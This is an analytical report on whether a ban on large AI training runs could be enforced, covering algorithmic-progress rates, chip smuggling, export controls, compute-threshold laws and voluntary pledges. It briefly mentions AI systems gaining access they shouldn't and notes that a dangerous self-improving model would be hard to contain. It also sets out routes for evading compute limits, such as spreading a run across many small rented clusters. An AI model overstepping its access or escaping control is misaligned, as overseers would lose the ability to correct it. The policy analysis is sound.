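If governments banned large training runs but allowed research and publication to continue, laboratories would keep finding ways to get the same results from less compute. A limit that kept dangerous models out of reach when the ban began might therefore not do so two years later. Governments could lower the limit, but each time they did, smaller data centres could break the ban. Smaller sites are harder to find, and searchers start to miss those with fewer than about 10,000 H100-equivalents.

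Barnett makes this argument in *The Closing Window*, which lists 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. He separates two problems. At monitored sites, a dangerous model might come to need less compute than the law allows, and governments could respond by lowering the limit. Elsewhere, the model might come to need so few chips that somebody could train it at an undiscovered site, and a lower limit would not help. Barnett concludes that governments would probably need some restrictions on research to restrain AI for more than a few months. Since he works at MIRI, the numbers behind the argument need checking against other sources.

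Even a strict limit may not hold for long if research continues. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, four times what their draft treaty would allow. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, a developer could legally train an equally capable model about 15 months later. If it falls 60-fold a year, the wait is about four months.

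### Why do the estimates run from 3 to 60 times a year?

Barnett cites both rates, which come from studies that measured different things. The lower one comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024). *Algorithmic progress in language models* compared how well about 230 models published between 2012 and 2023 predicted the next word in standard texts, such as a collection of Wikipedia articles. It then fitted a formula that relates prediction error to a model's size, the amount of text it learned from and the year it appeared. The effect of the year shows that the compute needed to reach the same error halved about every eight months, or fell by a factor of 2.8 a year.

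The 95 per cent interval for the halving time was 5 to 14 months, equivalent to an improvement of 1.8 to 5.3 times a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 2 to 6 times a year and cites a 2024 study, so its range probably comes from the same evidence. Epoch AI reports that updated data widened the interval to 1.5 to 64 times a year.

Ho and colleagues deliberately left out post-training, which has since become much more important. Scher included it in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). For each score level on an index of ten tests, he measured how fast the least compute any model had used to reach it fell between 2023 and 2025. The median fall was 16-fold a year, and an average weighted towards the levels with better data was nearly 60-fold.

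The full version of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* shows how noisy this method is. One capability level gave a rate of 2× a year and another gave 30,000×. The 30,000× estimate starts with xAI's Grok 3, and about a week later Anthropic released a model at the same level that had taken far less compute. The gap arose because xAI had used a lot of chips, not because anyone had invented a much better method in that week. When Scher removed Grok 3 and another disputed model, the average fell to 44× but the median stayed at 16×. He expects a rate of about 20× a year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2× to 200×.

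A direct comparison suggests that fast progress is at least possible. The Chinese company Alibaba released two Qwen models seven and a half months apart, and the later one beat the earlier one with about a tenth of the training compute. Part of its advantage came from reasoning at length before answering, but Scher found that the two performed similarly even before the later model was trained to do this.

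Scher measured "catch-up", or how quickly other developers can match something that already exists. Catching up is easier than going first because a follower knows that the goal is reachable and can train a small model on a larger one's answers, a method called distillation. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97 per cent of the larger model's abilities with 3 per cent of the compute. Some developers also train their models to do well on popular tests, which makes progress look faster than it is.

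*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), from a team that Ho also led, used both approaches. Its main statistical estimate is a factor of 6 a year, but this depends heavily on 12 models from Meta's Llama family. Following individual records, as Scher did, gave a median factor of 10 a year, with results ranging from 2 to 400.

| Source | What it measured | Fall in compute needed per year | Range given |
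|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Word prediction, 2012–2023, pre-training only | 3× | 1.5× to 64× |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Combined test scores, mostly pre-training | 6× | 2× to 50× |
| Epoch AI | Informal judgement, all training | 10× | 2× to 50× |
| Scher | Catch-up on ten tests, 2023–2025 | 16× to 60× | 2× to 200× |

Other published figures are close to the lowest rate in the table. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post, lists Ho's rate alongside figures of about 4 times, from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and 3 times, implied by a study of prices. These figures only weakly support one another, because Amodei's is a guess and the price study measured the cost of running models.

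A 60-fold yearly gain can't have lasted long. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2, and six years at that rate would produce a gain of more than 40 billion times. Even a 10-fold yearly gain would imply a millionfold gain over that period, which Epoch AI finds hard to explain given how similar the two models' designs are.

The rate of progress that matters for a ban depends on whether anybody has already built the dangerous model. If somebody has, others may be able to train their own models on its answers, and the catch-up rate applies. If the ban came early enough, there would be no such model to learn from, and progress towards the first one would probably be slower.

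### From 10,000 chips to 16

Suppose a dangerous model needs 10,000 H100-equivalents today. The draft treaty from Scher and colleagues would leave clusters of up to 16 unregistered, so the ban would be in serious trouble once 16 were enough. The time this takes is

years = ln(chips needed now ÷ chips needed later) ÷ ln(yearly fall in compute)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Going from 10,000 chips to 16 is a 625-fold fall, and ln 625 is 6.44. At 3 times a year, that gives 6.44 ÷ 1.10, or 5.9 years. At 60 times, it gives 6.44 ÷ 4.09, or 1.6 years.

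| Yearly fall in compute | Until 1,000 chips are enough | Until 100 are enough | Until 16 are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 5.9 years |
| 10× | 1 year | 2 years | 2.8 years |
| 60× | 7 months | 13 months | 1.6 years |

The early columns matter more to inspectors than the last one. Satellites rarely detect a site with only 1,000 chips, so at the slowest of these rates inspectors would lose their best search tool after about two years. They would then depend on chip records and informants.

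The legal limit on training compute would have to fall as well. In 100 days, 10,000 H100-equivalents perform about 9 × 10^25 FLOP, and 16 perform about 1.4 × 10^23. Under a fixed limit of 10^25 FLOP, a model that initially needed the larger amount would become legal to train after two years if research cut the required compute by a factor of 3 each year, or after about six months if the factor were 60.

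These times assume that every run lasts equally long, although a patient developer could use fewer chips for longer. They assume that the dangerous level of capability is known and fixed, but nobody can yet say where it lies. The rate has to stay the same throughout the 625-fold fall, even though Scher observed some of his levels for less than a year. The people with the hidden chips also have to know about the new methods, which they would if laboratories kept publishing.

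The most doubtful assumption is that research continues at its past rate after governments ban large tests. It could slow for lack of compute, or speed up because AI agents now do much of the work. The startup Mirendil reported in October 2026 that one researcher with AI agents had trained a coding model with between 100 billion and 500 billion parameters in three and a half months. The project cost less than $10 million, and agents wrote more than 99 per cent of the code. The Chinese technology outlet 字母榜 doubts, in *什么？一个人就能训练大模型，指标还能硬刚K3V4？* (2026), that the project makes such models much easier to build. Still, the project suggests that governments could not count on a shortage of engineers to slow research under a ban.

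### Training spread over many sites

Better methods can also let a developer do a large run without a large data centre. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes training spread over several clusters from training on chips that many people contribute. Both could make a run harder to detect and to shut down.

The usual obstacle to training over the internet is the amount of data the chips have to exchange. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a run that reduced this enough to train a model with 72 billion parameters over ordinary connections. It was the largest run of this kind when the paper was published in March 2026. Each participant trained separately for 30 steps and then shared an update compressed more than 146-fold. Anyone with suitable hardware could join.

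The finished Covenant model scored 67.1 per cent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Meta's Llama 2, a model of similar size trained in a conventional data centre, scored 65.6. Llama 2 did better on several other tests, though it was trained on nearly twice as much text. Because Llama 2 dates from 2023, the result shows that training over the internet can produce a model roughly as good as a respectable one from that year, but it is little evidence that such training can produce a leading model. Judging by its size and training text, the Covenant model took about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly a thousandth of the compute used to train Grok 4.

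Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) finds that the largest training runs over the internet have grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for the leading models. If both trends continued, internet training would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts this will happen this decade, because volunteers and small companies would struggle to gather enough chips. The biggest volunteer computing project ever, which simulated proteins, could have performed about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. Spreading a run more widely also takes more compute. Extrapolating from small experiments, Epoch AI suggests that a run on 10,000 separate groups of chips might need six times as much compute as a centralized one.

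That makes volunteers less of a concern, but a state could buy or divert its own chips. The connections between sites are also becoming less of a problem. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) calculates how fast a link two data centres would need to keep their chips busy 90 per cent of the time while training a model with 5 billion parameters. In one case, the usual method needed 183 gigabits a second, and the new one needed less than 1.

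The MIRI draft treaty originally had a weakness in detecting unregistered distributed training. It required owners to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, and it counted separate machines as one cluster if fast links joined them or they worked on the same job. Unregistered distributed training was therefore illegal, but inspectors who found one small group of chips might not be able to show that it was part of a larger cluster.

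Robi Rahman of MIRI examined this with a simulator that extends the results of published experiments to much bigger runs. In response, MIRI added a memory limit that also requires owners to register any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) estimates that the limit nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a leading model and forces the evader to use five times as many sites, bringing the total to tens of thousands. Technicians would have to visit each site, and any technician could report it.

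MIRI therefore considers it highly unlikely that anyone could keep such a network secret. But according to its summary of Rahman's later paper, a developer could exceed 10^26 FLOP with under $4 billion of hardware in groups too small to require monitoring, and the expense would not stop one who badly wanted a leading model. These claims are compatible if the risk of exposure, rather than the price, is the main protection. Both depend on simulations of runs far larger than anyone has tried, and exposure depends on good chip records and willing informants.

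Ansari describes the view, held by some critics, that AI computing is just ordinary distributed computing, so governing it would require control over nearly all computers. Ansari warns that if distributed training keeps improving, large training runs might stop being physically detectable within a decade.

### Longer thinking and released models

A limit on training compute does not cover the gains a model makes after training by working longer on each answer. Epoch AI estimates that the first reasoning models did as well on science and mathematics tests as ordinary models trained with roughly ten times as much compute. If better training methods cut the compute needed by a factor of three each year, they would take about two years to achieve the same saving.

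This gain requires extra computing every time somebody uses the model. That could help inspectors. Barnett points out that a model that becomes dangerous only when it runs on a great many chips may need a large cluster that inspectors already watch. But *Beyond Training* (2026) warns that many small installations might together do as much computing as one large one, with none of them big enough to notice.

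Public models also weaken a ban, because their developers have already used the compute needed to train them. Somebody who downloads such a model can train it further, use its answers to teach a smaller one, or have it help with research. Barnett gives 10,000 to 100,000 chips as the number a leading model may need for training, but running it takes only a few.

Barnett would let people keep using existing models, since he does not think they are catastrophically dangerous. If somebody released a model that was catastrophically dangerous, governments would have to control every cluster able to run it, which he thinks could be prohibitively difficult. Keeping the model private would only partly help, because developers normally make many copies during training and nobody has a reliable way to prove to another country that every copy has been deleted. A dangerous model that could do AI research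 would be especially hard to contain, since it could keep finding better methods without any large training run.

A research ban would do little about a model already in circulation. It would have to come before anyone trained the model, and Barnett warns that there may be no clear signal that it is time to impose the ban.

### Would the ban slow research by itself?

All the rates in the table come from years when the largest training runs were growing quickly. A ban would stop that growth, and there is some evidence that progress in methods would also slow.

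Gundlach and colleagues reconstruct a total gain of about 3,360-fold between 2012 and 2023, or 2.1 times a year. The transformer and the Chinchilla rule for balancing model size against data both help more at large scale. The other improvements they included together gave only a 2.6-fold gain over the whole period.

In the worked example, a dangerous model might need 10,000 chips today, and not far more, partly because developers already use the transformer. The transformer therefore cannot reduce the number again. To reduce it further, researchers would have to find something new without running large tests.

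It could be difficult to tell from small experiments which ideas will work at large scale. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". The reverse also happens. Teaching a model as small as GPT-2 to reason would probably have been a waste of effort, but it became very valuable with larger models.

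There is good reason not to rely on this, because the reconstruction leaves out better training data and everything discovered after 2023, including reasoning. Epoch AI notes that models improved over roughly the past year without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is the likelier explanation. Researchers may be able to keep improving data with small experiments.

The effect would also depend on where governments set the limit. If the trend in Barnett's earlier study continues, the median innovation of 2028 would take about 10^24 FLOP to develop. A limit of 10^27 FLOP would allow nearly all such work, while a limit of 10^24 would start to restrict it. A higher limit is easier to police, but it would slow research less.

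The disagreement matters much less for a short pause. Over six months, the 10,000 chips in the example would fall to about 5,800 at 3 times a year, 3,200 at 10 times and 1,300 at 60 times. A government could allow for this by setting its limit at a tenth of the compute it thought dangerous. That margin would last about two years at the lowest rate and seven months at the highest, so a six-month pause could probably work without a research ban. Barnett's wording, "more than a few months", is consistent with this.

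The margin's value depends on how accurately the government guesses where the danger starts. When large runs resume, methods found during the pause could also cause the sudden jump that Lifland fears.

### What evidence would decide it?

The most useful experiment would repeat the work of Gundlach and colleagues with much larger models, training old and new designs at 10^21 or 10^22 FLOP. Their runs used at most about 10^18 FLOP, and they extrapolated the results to budgets more than a thousand times as large. If the gap between old and new designs kept widening, that would support the view that progress depends on large runs. If it stopped widening, a ban on large runs would probably do less to slow research.

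Another test is under way at Marin, an open project that began at Stanford University and has been training a 535-billion-parameter model in public. 虎嗅网's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026) puts the run at about 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly three times the limit in the MIRI draft treaty. The team first trained four much smaller models, using about 1 per cent of that compute. These showed a sign of instability, which the team corrected before the main run.

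According to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026), the team also published a prediction of the finished model's score on a standard test of text prediction. Pre-training is due to end on 1 December. An accurate prediction would suggest that researchers can learn a good deal about a large run without doing one. It would be weaker evidence about new methods, because predicting how one design will perform is easier than finding out which of many untested ideas will work at full size.

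AI companies could answer that harder question from their own records. Because they test ideas in stages, they know how often a small test led them to the right one. They also know how much compute they spend on post-training, which outsiders would need to know to measure progress there. A government considering a ban could ask them for both figures.

Scher also made a testable forecast. In September 2025, the least compute known to have produced a model scoring 65 on his index was 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. He predicted that a year later the figure would be about 1.9 × 10^23, a 20-fold fall. A critic who thought his method unreliable predicted 3 × 10^23, a fall of about 13-fold. If either prediction proves close, 3 times a year is too low an estimate of how fast developers can reduce the compute needed to match existing models. But that result wouldn't show how fast methods improve when nobody is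 allowed to build a better model to catch up with.

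## What has the enforcement of existing AI rules shown?

No government has banned large training runs, so nobody knows how well such a ban could be enforced. But governments enforce weaker rules. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and the EU and two American states impose duties on developers who train models with more than a set amount of compute. AI companies have also made voluntary promises. The export controls provide the best evidence of the three, because many people have had strong reasons to break them.

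### How many chips reached China?

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, enforces the export controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents to China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3 per cent of the world's AI compute and a third of China's.

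Epoch AI reached this figure in two ways. First, it used indictments and news investigations to collect 12 cases of chips that had allegedly left legitimate channels. These cases involve about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling. Second, it multiplied the number of sellers in China by the amount each one probably sells. The two methods gave central estimates of 530,000 and 700,000.

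The first method depends heavily on the share of smuggling that is detected. Epoch AI guesses that this is about a quarter, partly because investigators catch similar shares of tax evasion and corporate fraud, but it considers anything from 10 to 80 per cent plausible. Dividing 282,000 by 10 per cent gives about 2.8 million, and dividing it by 80 per cent gives about 350,000, before any allowance for false allegations.

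Other estimates are similar, though not independent. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents by extending a 2024 estimate from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Epoch AI's second method also follows the CNAS approach. CNAS (2025) searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. Sellers' claimed stock implied a total of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, but CNAS warned that these data were patchy and probably unreliable.

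Sellers can advertise because Chinese law does not prohibit selling the chips. If China joined a ban on training runs and made undeclared chips illegal, the advertisements would disappear and researchers would lose half of their evidence. But Chinese police could then search the warehouses, which American investigators can't do now.

Epoch AI estimates that the compute smuggled each year tripled from 159,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025. The chips had become more powerful, and in April 2025 the United States began requiring a licence for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed to comply with the earlier rules. That gave Chinese buyers more reason to turn to smugglers. A training-run ban would probably also increase demand for undeclared chips and raise their price.

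### How the cases came to light

The biggest case involves Supermicro, an American server maker. US prosecutors charged several of its employees with sending $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware to a front company that passed servers on to China. The indictment says that $510 million worth reached China in April and May 2025, and Epoch AI reads other passages as implying that at least half of the total did. BIS had put a hold on shipments to the front company long before the case became public.

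The second biggest came from comparing two counts. According to Bloomberg reporting that Epoch AI cites, Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips since 2023, but Nvidia could find only about 86,000 of them at the company's sites. A chip registry would also work by comparing counts. The gap of 50,000 does not prove smuggling, and Epoch AI's calculations allow for the possibility that none of those chips went to China.

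According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, customs records for 2024 and 2025 show $3.8 billion of Chinese server imports from Malaysia but only $0.6 billion of corresponding Malaysian exports. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents. This gap supports the other estimates, although countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons. It does not identify who was involved and would not help an inspector find any particular server.

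Inspections can also miss smuggling when they are meant to check something else. One broker arranged a $120 million equipment order so large that it triggered a mandatory visit from Nvidia to make sure the equipment was properly installed. Epoch AI still counts the order's 2,400 chips as smuggled.

American law allows up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine for each wilful export violation. The case against Hao Global, which involved 1,776 H100s, led to a plea deal, but most of the larger allegations were still unproven in April 2026. A conviction doesn't bring the chips back. Epoch AI points out that detecting smuggling is easier than intercepting it, because catching a repeat offender reveals the earlier shipments. This helps with counting chips but comes too late to stop a training run. If half of the Supermicro hardware had ended up in one data centre, it could have reached 10^27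 FLOP, the highest of the proposed limits, in five and a half months.

### Thousands of chips and tens of chips

Sorting Epoch AI's 12 cases by size shows what investigators and journalists have been able to find.

| Chips in the case | Cases | Total chips | Total H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 or more | 2 | 130,000 | 252,000 |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 7 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| 100 to 999 | 1 | 400 | 126 |
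| Fewer than 100 | 2 | 66 | 21 |

Two cases account for about 90 per cent of the compute. Reporters who investigated the Chinese market found the two smallest cases, a college student with six chips and a merchant in Shenzhen with 60.

Small shipments are probably much more common than the table suggests. In July 2024 the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors advertising restricted chips, and many of them had dozens to sell each month. If 70 distributors each sold two dozen a month, they would sell about 20,000 chips a year, or 300 times as many as in the two small cases. Nobody could say where most of the distributors' chips went.

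This evidence is fairly encouraging for a ban at 10^27 FLOP. Anyone smuggling 100,000 chips has to involve manufacturers, brokers, shippers and banks, and large schemes have come to light, although often late. The same evidence is discouraging for the MIRI draft treaty, because its limit of 16 H100s for unregistered clusters is fewer chips than the Shenzhen merchant sold. 660,000 H100-equivalents would make about 41,000 clusters of that size.

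The AI Futures Project's upper estimate of what China could secretly divert was 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute, but smugglers have already moved about 3 per cent. The two situations differ because the United States knew about the smuggling, and no treaty allowed its inspectors to count chips in China. Still, a treaty that left the smuggled chips undeclared would start with a larger hidden stock than that estimate allows for.

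Tracking chips under export controls is harder in some ways than it could be under a treaty, because the United States has no complete register of AI chips and a treaty could create one. It is easier in other ways, because smugglers are mostly traders looking for a profit, while a government with a secret project could use its intelligence service and wouldn't need to advertise.

### Location checks are still mostly optional

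BIS has too little money and outdated technology, Avellar writes in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, a report from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. The Trump administration requested $450 million for the bureau for 2027. That would have to cover every kind of controlled export, and is less than a fifth of the value of the hardware in the Supermicro case.

Avellar therefore recommends checks that companies could carry out for BIS within about a year. Inspectors would visit data centres only for the riskiest sales. Video tours are cheaper, but a dishonest owner could stage one or fake it with AI. Timing a chip's replies would reveal little about chips in transit or in a warehouse, where smugglers often divert them before anybody has plugged them in. But if a chip never replied, investigators would at least have a reason to ask its buyer where it was.

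US law does not yet generally require such checks. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was still asking Congress for a Chip Security bill at the end of November 2026, according to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Nvidia has its own location tool, but BIS does not run it.

Rules published in the Federal Register (2026) in January add requirements for chip sales to China that need a licence. An independent laboratory must test every shipment before it leaves the United States, the buyer must screen its customers, and the applicant must list remote users from China and seven other places. The laboratory can confirm that a shipment contains the chips on the licence, but it can't confirm what happens to them after they arrive.

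### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese developer doesn't need to smuggle chips if it can rent them in another country. Epoch AI left rented chips out of its estimate because the export controls generally allowed renting at the time. In November, BIS (2026) announced a rule to stop companies from using foreign data centres to get around the controls. The rule took effect on 19 November.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that a supplier now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will provide "significant" computing to companies whose headquarters or parent companies are in China, Macau or other places under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers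 it processes. An H100 performs about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, or about 16,000 units, so the threshold equals roughly 750 H100s.

At the assumed useful speed of an H100-equivalent, 750 chips would take 15 days to reach 10^24 FLOP, five months to reach 10^25 and 42 years to reach 10^27. The rule would therefore make it hard to rent enough computing in one place to train a leading model, but would leave plenty of computing for experiments. It counts data centres together if an operator has linked them to work as one. It doesn't obviously stop a developer from renting 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected companies and spreading a training run across them.

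The rule also covers chips that change hands or change use after the original sale. Data centres that were already providing this much computing to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or face restrictions on future exports. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil now face licence requirements too, because BIS sees a risk that buyers there will pass chips on. Buyers there with American parent companies can qualify for an exclusion.

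BIS will depend on data centre operators to know who their customers are. An operator has contracts and payment records, so it can usually tell when it is renting chips to a large Chinese company. It would have more trouble detecting that a newly formed company in Singapore was secretly acting for one. The rule had been in force for only a few weeks by early December, which is too short to judge whether it works.

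BIS has also had trouble making clear what its rules already prohibited. In May 2025 it announced that it would not enforce worldwide controls left by the Biden administration. According to Quartz (2026), it was then unclear whether Chinese companies' subsidiaries in places like Malaysia could buy advanced Nvidia chips without a licence. A year later BIS said these subsidiaries had needed a licence since November 2023, wherever they were, according to Crowell & Moring (2026), another law firm. Morrison Foerster finds the November rule's statements about earlier remote-access deals open to challenge as well. A ban on training runs would have the same problem if companies could not tell which runs it covered. An inspector might find the chips and still be unable to show that anybody had broken the law.

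### Laws that use a compute threshold

Laws in the EU, California and New York use training compute to determine which developers have extra duties. All three require developers to report or manage risks, and none bans a training run, whatever its size.

| Law | Compute threshold | Main duties | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, secure the model and report serious incidents | €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
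| California's SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | Publish safety information and report serious incidents, usually within 15 days; companies with revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety plan | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 FLOP and revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety plan and report serious incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeated violation |

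A model above the EU threshold is presumed to pose "systemic risk" unless its developer persuades the European Commission otherwise. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has crossed the threshold or will. *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance* (Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio, 2024) describes the threshold as a number of operations per second, but the Act counts the total used in training, so a developer can't avoid the duties by using slower chips.

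All three laws start from the developer's own count of its training compute. The Commission can go further than the states because the Act lets it demand documents and test a model, with access to the source code if necessary. But neither the Commission nor the states check the count independently. California can punish a large developer for a false statement and protects employees who report serious dangers, so a whistleblower may be its best chance of discovering a hidden run. California also passed a law on audit standards in September 2026, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026). Auditors could make the state less dependent on the developer's word if they examined computing records.

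The penalties have had little time to matter. California's law took effect in January 2026, the Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models in August 2026, and New York's law does not apply until January 2027. A fine for misreporting compute is unlikely so far under any of these rules, because no authority has an independent figure to compare with the developer's.

Regulators rarely need an exact figure for the training compute used by the best-known companies. Epoch AI's outside estimate for Grok 4 is 50 times the EU threshold, so a 30 per cent error would not change whether the law covered it. Precise counts matter for models near the threshold, many of which come from smaller developers whose training gets less attention.

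Compliance with these laws is weak evidence about compliance with a ban. A company that reports crossing 10^25 FLOP gets more paperwork but can still sell its model. If the same report meant abandoning the model, the company would have far more reason to undercount or to split the run into parts. A ban would also require notice before a run began, whereas notice two weeks after a run crosses the threshold is early enough for a safety assessment.

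President Biden's order on AI required companies to report plans to train models with more than 10^26 FLOP, as Bernabei and colleagues describe, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. In his November 2026 essay, Amodei proposed letting the government block the training of a model that posed an unacceptable risk to the public. This power would go well beyond any of the three laws.

### The White House agreement

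On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies (Nvidia, SpaceX, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google) signed a one-page agreement on AI safety. The companies promised "robust internal controls" against hacking and partnerships with outside auditors. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that the standards also cover AI systems gaining access to things they shouldn't, and that Trump planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety.

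The agreement does not limit training, research or publication. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and letting companies police themselves. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but it includes no consequences for companies that ignore it and no details of how it would be enforced.

Outsiders could confirm that the companies signed and, if a company disclosed it, that it had hired an auditor, but they could not tell from the agreement what counts as a robust control or whether a company had one. According to The News International, Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, welcomed the auditors but wanted them to report to a federal agency instead of company leaders. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, answered concerns about enforcement by saying existing laws would punish companies that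 neglected security. Safety advocates objected that those laws apply only after the damage is done. An auditor who reported to an agency could warn of problems earlier, provided the agency had the power to act.

The government's separate arrangement for testing new models before release is even harder to check from outside. Forlini (2026) reported in August that participation was voluntary and that the White House did not plan to publish the testing framework. The public therefore couldn't know what a model had to pass or whether it had passed.

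### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic has made the most specific promise about training. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The delay is mainly meant to improve the security of the model's weights and its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as intended. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that no incident prompted the decision and that the company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January. Amodei opposes a general pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable.

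Amodei thinks six weeks is very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to a passage from his essay quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). The AI Futures Project instead measured the delay by how much later dangerous capabilities would arrive. Its model gave a median of only two to three days, though Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks this is slightly too low.

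So delaying one large run by 42 days might delay AI progress by less than a tenth of that time, mainly because Anthropic is continuing its research and can start in January with better methods and data than it had in November. This fits the argument that a ban on large runs does little by itself if research continues. But the estimate comes from a group that wants a much longer slowdown, and nobody has observed the effect. Six weeks is also very short. A ban lasting years would eventually force researchers to work without any new large models, and the estimate is of little use for predicting the effect of that.

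Outsiders have little way of confirming the delay. Anthropic's data centres would stay busy with customers and experiments, so satellite images and power readings would not show whether a particular run had begun. The public also heard about the delay only after it had started. A release later in 2027 would not confirm it either, since companies change release dates for many reasons.

People inside the company could confirm it. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had recently reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It estimated that the company was improving its models at certain well-defined tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Reviewers with that access could ask to see the job records for November and December. Anthropic also went public on 19 November, so a false statement about something this important could expose it to claims from investors.

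Amodei's second promise may matter more. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new leading model to help develop the next ones. Lifland estimates that if the company did this throughout the period when AI systems take over AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which Lifland expects would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

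The waiting period is also a harder promise to check than the pre-training delay. An auditor can confirm the delay by establishing that one very large job did not run, but the waiting period covers every research job for two weeks, including jobs that used a few chips for an hour.

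## What would each ban cost, and who would bear it?

A government that banned large training runs, publication or small experiments would burden others, and each ban would affect a different group. Anthropic, by contrast, chose its own delay and will bear the consequences.

| Ban | Who would bear most of the cost | Rough scale | Main losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs above 10^27 FLOP | Leading AI companies and their investors | 5,000 technical staff | Profits and benefits from better models |
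| Training runs above 10^24 FLOP | The same companies, smaller developers and most owners of AI chips | Thousands of data centres | The same, plus the right to train mid-sized models |
| Publication | Scientists, open-source developers and countries behind the leaders | 70,000 people who attend the top AI conferences | Access to other people's discoveries |
| Small experiments | Universities, small companies and hobbyists | Up to tens of millions of people with basic knowledge of AI | Freedom to experiment, and privacy |

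Scher and colleagues collected these headcounts to work out whom inspectors might have to watch. Most of these people would never break a ban, but they would all have to know what it prohibited.

### Companies, investors and host governments

A training-run ban would hurt the fewest people, but they are rich and well organised. Epoch AI had counted 20.2 million AI chips. Scher and colleagues price a set of sixteen H100s at about $31,000 each, and at that price all the chips would cost more than $600 billion. The owners could still use their chips to serve customers, but their investors would lose the profits they expected from better models.

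Users would also miss out on the better models that developers would otherwise have trained. Scher and colleagues count this among the drawbacks of their treaty, and they want the halt to last for decades if necessary. People could keep using today's models, and developers could still build specialised systems such as self-driving cars. The effect on developers depends on the compute limit. A ban on training runs above 10^27 FLOP would affect only a few of them. A limit of 10^24 FLOP would stop even a start-up from training its own equivalent of gpt-oss-120B, which OpenAI gives away and which took about 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train.

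Either limit would require chip owners to register and admit inspectors. In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Scott Alexander (2026) guesses that the chip rules in the AI Futures Project's Plan A would raise prices by a few per cent. He compares them with American rules for addictive medicines, which also require factories and sellers to register. Under those rules, a month's supply of Xanax costs only $14, but patients sometimes miss prescriptions or face severe shortages.

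Ordinary phones and laptops would be exempt at first, because training one leading model on them would require linking 5 to 10 per cent of all those in the world. If production were on course to roughly double, Plan A would consider capping it or redesigning the chips.

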